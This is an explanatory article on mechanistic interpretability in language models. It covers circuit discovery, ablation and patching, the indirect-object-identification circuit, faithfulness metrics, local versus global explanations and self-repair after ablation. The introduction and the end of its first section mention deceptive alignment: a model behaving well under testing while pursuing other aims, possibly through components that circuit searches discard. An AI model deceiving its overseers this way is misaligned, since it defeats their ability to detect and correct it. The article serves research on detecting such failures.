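# Local and global explanations of model behaviour, and the mechanisms that local searches can miss

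## Circuits in language models and how researchers search for them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out its internal computation. In language models, the usual unit of explanation is the circuit, a subset of the model's internal parts and connections that produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Much of the interest in circuits comes from AI safety, because tests of a model's outputs can miss some failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while it pursues other aims. A reliable account of the model's internals might expose such a failure, but whether current methods could provide one depends a good deal on how researchers find circuits.

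### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers.

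Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, move information between tokens. A head compares the query vector at the position receiving information with the key vector at each position that could supply it, turns the matches into weights, and copies over a weighted mix of the value vectors from those positions. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

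Components do not hand their results only to the next layer. Each one adds its output to a running vector at its token position, the residual stream, and every later layer reads from that same vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, its content after the last layer is a plain sum:

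residual stream = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

An output from the first layer is therefore still in the sum when the tenth layer reads that sum, unless a component in between has cancelled it. Early components can feed any later component directly, however many layers separate them.

This is why researchers draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the rule in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. A head receives edges from every component in earlier layers, an MLP receives those and also edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output node receives edges from every other node. Each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value), so a head in the second layer of GPT-2 small, with 14 possible sources, accounts for 42 edges, and a head in the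 last layer accounts for 432. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts the model's total at 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph, and there are too many possible subsets to test them all, so every search method takes shortcuts.

Heads and neurons are not always the best units for describing a circuit, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (its internal values on a given input) that a trained dictionary picks out and that stands for one recognisable concept.

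### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something else, running the rest of the model, and seeing what changes. The result depends on which replacement they use.

Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is the easiest kind to carry out, but zero has no special meaning inside the model. Later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, and removing that offset can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are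 Not Robust*, this deletes the information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If every reference prompt contains names, a head's average output can still indicate that a name is present, but not which one.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it took on some other prompt. Researchers usually repeat this with many prompts and average the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from mean ablation, which averages the values first and inserts that single average. The two methods can give different answers because later layers are nonlinear.

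Resample ablation is also a form of activation patching, the technique of copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart, and check how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every activation of interest shows where the model handles the landmark.

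The second prompt determines what the map can show. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would reveal the parts that register the language. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that distinguish the two politicians. It misses a component that registers that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts, even if the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold for the prompts in the experiment and don't support claims about behaviour on others.

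The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying a value from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the model needs the original value to maintain the behaviour, while copying from the normal run into the altered one tests whether that value is enough to restore it. A finer version, path patching, changes what one component sends to a chosen target without changing what it sends elsewhere.

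### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research found the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) averaged 3.56.

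Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched each head's direct path to the logits, one head at a time, using values from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the later layers had a large effect. Three of them, the name mover heads, attend from the end of the sentence to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. When the researchers applied a name mover head's copying weights to the vector for a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

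To find out why these heads copy "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues ran another round of patching, aimed at the name movers' queries, and found four heads in the two layers before the name movers. When they patched all four at once, the name movers put more of their attention on the first "John". They called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. Tracing the circuit back another step, to the second "John", they found duplicate token heads, which attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. In forward order, the circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it, and copies the other name.

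The circuit also includes induction heads, which work with previous token heads to detect the repetition by a second route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup heads do little until someone ablates the name movers, and then they take over the copying.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of such a sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result fits their account of the mechanism.

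The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. That is 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of its pairs of head and token position, because the circuit includes each head only at the positions where it performs its function. Mean-ablating every other pair reduced the logit difference by 0.46, from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The MLPs were left intact. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads explain how attention contributes but could not perform the task alone.

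### Measuring faithfulness

How closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, with everything outside it ablated, is its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' 87% is one version of the measure. Its drawback is that it ignores how well the model would score with nothing in the circuit at all. Most later work corrects for this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

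(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the performance measure, usually a logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit alone reaches 3.0, and the fully ablated model still manages 1.5. The raw ratio is 3.0 / 3.5, or 86%. The formula gives (3.0 − 1.5) / (3.5 − 1.5) = 0.75, because part of the circuit's apparent success was there for free.

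A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated model. Scores can fall outside that range. If the search drops components that work against the right answer, the circuit can outperform the full model and score above 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an IOI circuit found by one automated method scored 1.486 under mean ablation.

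The score also depends on the kind of ablation. Zhang and colleagues measured a normalised score for the original 26-head circuit on the same task and got 0.956 under mean ablation but 0.644 under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, after comparing the methods of seven well-known studies and finding that no two were the same. They argued that a faithfulness score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit, and that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. A claim that a circuit is "90% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the score was measured.

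### The usual search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several such studies had followed the same workflow, and automated its most laborious part. The workflow is still widely used.

Researchers start with a behaviour narrow enough to measure. One common example is the Greater-Than task, in which a model reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. They then build a dataset of such prompts and pair each one with an altered version that removes the relevant information. In this task, the altered version has a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no end years. They also choose a metric, such as the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and decide whether to divide the model into attention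 heads and MLPs, into neurons, or into features.

The search then scores the connections. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and moves back through the graph, patching one edge at a time with its value from the altered prompt. If the model's output distribution barely changes, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. On Greater-Than, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already identified all 68.

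Testing edges one by one is slow in a large model, so many researchers now estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's output by the slope of the loss at the receiving end:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is the output on the normal prompt, z′ the output on the altered one, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. However, the estimate uses the slope at a single point, where the loss can be flat even if the full change from z to z′ would affect it greatly. Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem with EAP-IG, a variant that averages the slope over several points (they used five) between the altered and the normal input.

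The researcher then averages each edge's score over the dataset, ranks the edges, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual target as at least 80% faithfulness on held-out prompts. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same 85% threshold, again with EAP-IG, to GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The researcher must then work out what each remaining part does. Other researchers skip the averaging and map the influences between features on a single prompt in an attribution graph.

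A high score at the end of this process shows that a small part of the model can carry most of a behaviour on the chosen prompts. As *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, it does not show how much the intact model depends on that part, since other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the circuit explains unusual cases. In Zhang and colleagues' mean-ablation test, the 26-head IOI circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but made the same mistake on only 15.2% of the prompts that it gets wrong. The model's errors are rare, 225 in a test set of 26,000 prompts, so they barely affect an average over the dataset. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the missing computation by restoring a selection of heads and positions that the circuit had left out. The expanded circuit reproduced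 75.1% of the errors in that test set, up from 14.2%, and its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

In that case, the worst outcome was a wrong name in a made-up sentence. A model that deceived its users might also do so on only a few prompts, and through parts that researchers had discarded as unimportant during a search. What can such a search miss, and does it matter for deception and the pursuit of goals?

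## What makes an explanation local or global

Researchers call an explanation local if it holds only within a limited range and global if it holds everywhere. Both terms come from explainable AI, an older field that mostly explains single predictions without looking inside the model, and where the range is a set of similar inputs. The evidence from a circuit search is limited in other ways too, and the search can miss different things because of each limit.

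### A simple model fitted near one input

The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains one prediction of any classifier by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. To explain a prediction about a text, LIME makes thousands of variants by deleting words, runs the classifier on each one, and fits a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight. It limits the number of words so that a person can read the result. The fit minimises

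Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the classifier, g is the simple model and z runs over the variants. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original input grows, so close variants count most. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

A small example shows how such a fit can be right locally and wrong globally. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ if x₂ is below 5, and −10 otherwise

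and fit a linear model around the point (1, 0) with σ = 1. A sample at (1, 5), where the function changes, counts less than a ten-billionth as much as a sample at (1, 0). The fit therefore returns g = x₁ and gives x₂ no weight. Near (1, 0) that is correct, since small changes to x₂ do nothing there. At (1, 6), however, g predicts 1 and the true value is −10.

Widening the neighbourhood doesn't solve the problem. Suppose x₁ stays at 1 and we fit the line to points spread evenly from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 10. The best line falls by 1.65 for each unit of x₂. It now reflects that x₂ matters, but it wrongly makes the effect gradual, and it predicts 3.75 at the original point, where the true value is 1.

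Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that this trade-off is general. They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit a simple model near a point and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They also proved that an explanation that fits one neighbourhood closely must fit some other neighbourhood badly, unless the function is as simple as the explanation. The error there is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any simple model of that kind could achieve. In the example, f drops by 11 at x₂ = 5 when x₁ is 1, so every straight line is off by at least 5.5 somewhere.

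Without further assumptions, a local explanation can reveal little about the rest of the function. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could be the true one. They proved that a gradient (the function's slope at the input) is not informative if the reader knows only that the function is differentiable, because too many functions share a value and a slope at one point and differ elsewhere, as f and the function x₁ do at (1, 0). Gradients become informative if the reader also knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small, or has a guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region. These proofs concern classifiers on tabular data and don't carry over directly to circuits, because a circuit researcher can also inspect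 the weights. But circuit researchers still need some assumption about what happens away from the tested points.

Local explanations can still expose a global fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations exposed the fault partly because the classifier used the same cue throughout. A fault confined to rare inputs would have appeared only if someone had asked for an explanation of one of them.

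### Four ways a circuit search can be local

LIME changes only the input. Circuit researchers also change values inside the model, so they must choose how large a change to make, how many parts to change together, and where to measure the effect. Each choice limits the search. A distant mechanism is computation that affects the model's behaviour but lies outside the neighbourhood a given search examined. A mechanism is distant only relative to a search, so even two attention heads in the same layer can form a distant mechanism for one search and an obvious one for another.

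The narrowest searches use a single prompt, and most others use a single task. For these searches, a distant mechanism is computation that matters on other prompts but is inactive on the chosen ones or identical across them. Adding more varied prompts brings a different risk. Rai and colleagues found that the usual search can merge separate mechanisms into one circuit when the model uses different mechanisms for different examples in the dataset.

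A search can also be local because it makes only small changes. At (1, 0), the slope of f with respect to x₂ is zero, so a gradient-based score would rank x₂ as irrelevant. Replacing the 0 with a 7, as activation patching might, changes the output from 1 to −10. The distant mechanism here is computation that responds only to a large enough change. Patching isn't fully global either, since the output would stay at 1 if the altered prompt supplied a 3.

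Changing one part at a time can also miss parts that matter. Suppose a decision tree labels a book review positive if it contains either "superb" or "excellent". In a review with both words, deleting either one changes nothing, although the label depends on them. This problem showed up when Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanation methods on classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so the important words were known. On decision trees, a method that removed words one by one did much worse than LIME, which deletes many words together and recovered over 90% of the important ones. In a circuit search, the corresponding distant mechanism is a set of parts whose effect appears only when the researcher changes several of them together.

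Automated searches differ on this point. ACDC's deletions are permanent, so it tests each later edge in a model already missing many edges. The result can then depend on the order of testing, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments. They compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which gives each component a number that sets the mix of its normal value and its value on the altered prompt. Subnetwork Probing trains all these numbers together to preserve the model's output while keeping as few components as possible, then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

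Finally, a search covers only certain layers, tokens or steps, and measures only a certain output. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses "local" in this sense, for a circuit that ends at an intermediate feature rather than at the model's logits. In one example from GPT-2 small, the paper traces an early-layer feature that is active on text inside square brackets to an earlier feature for the opening bracket. In the text "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", that earlier feature supplied 104% of the activation at a "1" and 314% at the "3". A share can exceed 100% when other contributions are negative, and at the "3", the closing bracket just before it activates a feature that contributes negatively. The analysis explains in detail why the bracket feature is active, but not what later layers do with it.

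A mechanism is distant from a search if it lies before, after or beside the stretch of computation the researcher examined, or if its effect appears in an output they didn't measure. For instance, a search that scores only the next token can miss a component that changes the answer several sentences later. Neuroscientists have met a similar problem with the timing of measurements. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage there later recover. An experimenter who measured only the immediate effect could easily overstate what the region contributes.

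The table sets out how the main methods compare. Its entries describe typical use, and researchers can adapt most of the methods.

| Method | Inputs | Size of change | Parts changed at once | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Variants of one input | Small and large, with small changes weighted more | Many input features | Whole model, from input to prediction |
| Activation patching | Chosen pairs of prompts | Full swap of values | Usually one component | From that component to the measured output |
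| Path patching | Chosen pairs of prompts | Full swap of values | Usually one path | The chosen path and whatever follows it |
| ACDC | One task | Full swap of values | One edge, on top of all earlier deletions | Whole graph, up to the measured output |
| Subnetwork Probing | One task | Full swap, once the numbers are rounded | All components together | Whole graph, up to the measured output |
| Edge attribution patching | One task | Estimated from a slope | One edge | Whole graph, up to the measured output |
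| Attribution graph | One prompt | Linear effects, with attention held fixed | One connection | From the input tokens to a chosen output |
| Virtual weights | Every prompt | None, since they come from the weights | One pair of features | One direct connection |
| Jacobian lens | Average over 1,000 prompts | Very small | One layer's residual stream at one token | From that layer to the last, at that token and later ones |

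The last two rows show most clearly that a method can be global in one sense and local in another. A virtual weight is the same on every prompt but covers a single direct connection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading words from a model's internal state. The lens averages over many prompts and positions but measures only the effect of very small changes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the effects it averages are concentrated on nearby tokens, so even its long reach is uneven.

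Subnetwork Probing is global in three of the four senses, but only within one task. Researchers have explained a model's behaviour across its whole training distribution only for small models trained on narrow problems, such as modular addition. Conmy and colleagues judged in 2023 that explaining this much was intractable for language models, which is why circuit research concentrates on individual tasks.

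### Local, localised, partial and unfaithful

A local explanation rests on evidence from a narrow set of prompts, but the mechanism it describes need not be localised, meaning confined to a few parts of the model. A search on one prompt might find a computation spread over hundreds of components. A mechanism can also be localised and still hard to find locally, because a search on ordinary prompts can miss a single head that acts only on rare ones. The IOI account is local and describes a localised mechanism, since Wang and colleagues used one type of sentence to trace the behaviour to 26 heads.

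Bereska and Gavves distinguish between how many cases an explanation covers, which makes it local or global, and how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for, which makes it partial or comprehensive. A local explanation is therefore not necessarily partial. The claim that a certain head always attends to the previous token could be true of every input, and therefore global, but still omit what the head does with the information. Ablation results are often partial in this way. As Hu and colleagues point out, an ablation can show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component computes, because several accounts of its role may predict the same effect.

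How widely an explanation applies also depends on its level of detail. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, while the heads that carried it out changed. Unlike a list of heads, a description of the algorithm would hold in all those cases.

An unfaithful explanation is wrong even where researchers tested it. In the numerical example, the fit around (1, 0) is local but faithful to its neighbourhood. A fit around (1, 5) would be unfaithful, because the jump runs through the middle of the neighbourhood and no straight line can fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the more realistic example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains an image's label by hiding patches of the image, and no selection of patches can express the colour of the whole picture.

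It is sometimes hard to tell whether an explanation of a model's internals is unfaithful. On the IOI task, replacing the model's activations along a single direction can change its answer by activating a normally dormant pathway outside the circuit. The direction then appears to carry the information, although the intact model may not use it that way. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition behind this argument would also classify intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the cases seen in practice to how the experimenters trained and evaluated their interventions.

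These distinctions matter because each fault needs a different remedy. A researcher can detect an unfaithful explanation by testing it more carefully on the same prompts, and can complete a partial one by studying the same parts in more detail. Neither step shows how far a local explanation holds, because it may pass every test within its neighbourhood. Finding that out requires testing it with new prompts, larger changes, more parts or a longer reach.

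### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows how convincing a local result can look. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for neuron 221 in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, they found a clear pattern in sentences from one dataset, a different pattern in a second dataset, and another in a third. Someone with only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt the pattern they found.

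The illusion also affected other directions in the activations, which are linear combinations of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed it partly to common text collections, which each cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space, which allows the same direction to line up with different concepts in different slices. They therefore distinguished directions that track a concept only in a small region of that space from those that track it across one dataset and those that track it everywhere.

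The case is hard to classify because the pattern is real within one dataset. The interpretation is faithful to that dataset, and more sentences from the same source would tend to confirm it. It is local in its inputs, but whether it is also partial depends on what the neuron does. If the neuron has one complicated function, each pattern describes only part of it, but if BERT uses the neuron for unrelated purposes, each pattern may fully describe one of them. Top-activating sentences can't distinguish these possibilities because they show when a neuron is active, not how later layers use its output.

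Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. Doing so would have shown that the interpretation of neuron 221 did not hold across datasets, although a pattern that holds on every dataset tested could still fail on another.

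## Backup heads and self-repair after a component is removed

An ablation is easy to interpret only if the rest of the model behaves as before, and in language models it often doesn't. Later components change their output when an earlier one is missing, which can hide most of the damage. A search that ablates one component at a time may therefore rank an important component as minor and overlook the ones that compensated for it.

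### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found this problem while checking their own circuit. The IOI circuit had several heads of each type, so they suspected that they had missed some name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output. To test this, they mean-ablated all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated their path patching on the damaged model. Several heads that had contributed little to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's logit, had weakened. One of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), now had a positive effect.

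Wang and colleagues took the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group, and called them backup name movers. They acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the heads attend and copy much as name movers do, two copy both names equally, one favours the wrong name, and one attends to the second mention of the wrong name and writes against it. Removing the name movers could not have changed the output of two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, because they sit in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third.

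A search that ablates one head at a time in the intact model would have missed most of these backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), this method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. Scoring that accounted for how heads changed after the name movers were removed did so 94% of the time.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

*The Hydra Effect*, by a team at Google DeepMind, reported compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, so the effect is not limited to one small model on one artificial task. The model's task was factual recall, with 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball".

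The team measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, not counting its influence through later layers. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute. They used resample ablation, which replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The team had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

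The changes in later layers explained the gap. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This self-repair is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off.

The late MLP layers compensated differently. In the intact model, they often lower the logit of the top answer, which erases part of what the attention layers have added. Ablating an attention layer that promoted the answer made these MLPs lower the logit by less. Compensation was strongest for ablations at the middle layers, where the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers supplied more of the repair after early ablations, but the MLPs' share grew when later layers were ablated, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response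 came from the MLPs.

### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

Both of these experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on general text, using the definition

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit. Replacing its output with a value from unrelated text usually brings its direct effect close to zero, so ΔDE is −3. If the logit falls by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2, which means that later parts of the model made up 2 of the 3 lost logits. If the logit falls by 4, the result is −1. Rushing and Nanda count that as downstream breakage, because later components have become worse at their own work.

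The definition covers only a head's direct effect on the output. It would miss most of the repair after an S-inhibition head is removed, for example, because such a head affects the answer mainly by redirecting the attention of other heads.

Rushing and Nanda ran the test on models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens from The Pile, a large text collection. Because a typical head has a sizeable direct effect on few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every family showed self-repair. Self-repair is therefore not limited to sentences about two names or to the removal of a whole layer.

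Repair was rarely complete, and the averages hid wide variation between tokens. When a given head was removed, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the entire loss on another. In the second case, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M, the size of its contribution to a token did not clearly indicate how much the logit would change without it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation and identified two of its sources.

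### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Some of the repair involves no attention head or MLP. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. If an ablation shortens the vector, the factor falls to S′, and everything still in the stream counts for more. For a head with no components after it, the logit changes by

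Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the correct answer has a logit of 10, a head contributes 1 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.2 and the second is −1.02. The logit therefore falls by 0.82 instead of 1, so the rescaling repairs 0.18. Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation tends to shorten the vector because components that favour the same token write in similar directions, whereas a replacement value from unrelated text is unlikely to line up with them. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, S was larger than S′ 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation, and 100% under zero ablation.

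They estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. This figure is only a rough guide. Dividing by a direct effect close to zero produces enormous percentages, which made the raw averages uninterpretable, so they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%. Normalisation matters less in some settings. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL on the IOI task. The rest of the model repaired 0.97 logits, of which normalisation accounted for about 0.14.

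The other source of self-repair is erasure by individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit drops by only 0.3. The head's direct effect was 1, so the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

A few neurons often did much of this repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, the neuron that most often ranked among the top ten repairers did so on only 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer also made small changes that partly cancelled out, so a short list of erasure neurons leaves some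 of the layer's response unexplained.

### How copy suppression produces repair

The best-understood case of erasure involves head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. On IOI prompts, this head seemed only to make the right answer less likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on general web text and found that it usually reduces a common kind of mistake.

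Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", copying it from the context. Head 10.7 then attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head suppresses a word only after an earlier component has predicted it from the context and the head has attended to its previous occurrence.

The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary, and for 85% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token, and for 96% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. They then deleted everything the head does except suppressing strongly predicted tokens that appear in the context. What remained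 reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, where 0% corresponds to removing its direct effect altogether.

On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit for "Mary". Ablating the name movers leaves head 10.7 with much less of a prediction to suppress, so the logit difference recovers without any component taking over the copying. McDougall and colleagues compared the contribution of every later head before and after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads, including 10.7, supplied 39% of the total self-repair.

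The backup heads normally attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues tried to find the signal that causes this change. Removing the most obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", made little difference to most of the backup heads. Those heads must respond mainly to something else in the name movers' output, which the paper did not identify.

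Suppression and backup also make up most of the repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. Gupta and colleagues measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from suppression heads subtracting less and 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and MLPs.

### Why a model would compensate for missing parts

A model in ordinary use never loses an attention head, so it is puzzling that training produces any protection against the loss. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that sets random internal values to zero so that a network does not come to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind team found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without it. It may still have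 strengthened the effect in GPT-2. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that there is a natural form of dropout, in which training itself occasionally breaks a component and so favours networks that can work without it.

Another possible explanation for self-repair is that many layers do similar work. Under what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer refines the current prediction of the next token in the residual stream. If several heads can copy a name, the earliest would copy it and leave a signal that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, the signal would be missing, so a later head would copy the name instead.

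Several observations fit this picture. The backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text, with no ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began to copy names on the IOI task too. Some heads also contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as they would if that output marked a task as complete. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) supports the broader claim about refinement, finding that layers in the second half of a model mostly refine the current prediction and have little influence on later computation. However, that limited influence also limits how much later layers can react to an ablation.

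The hypothesis fits less well in earlier layers. Rushing and Nanda saw no obvious repair of previous token heads or induction heads, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Many circuits also depend on several steps in a fixed order. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads have to act before the name movers, and a later head can't easily take over a step whose result other heads have already used.

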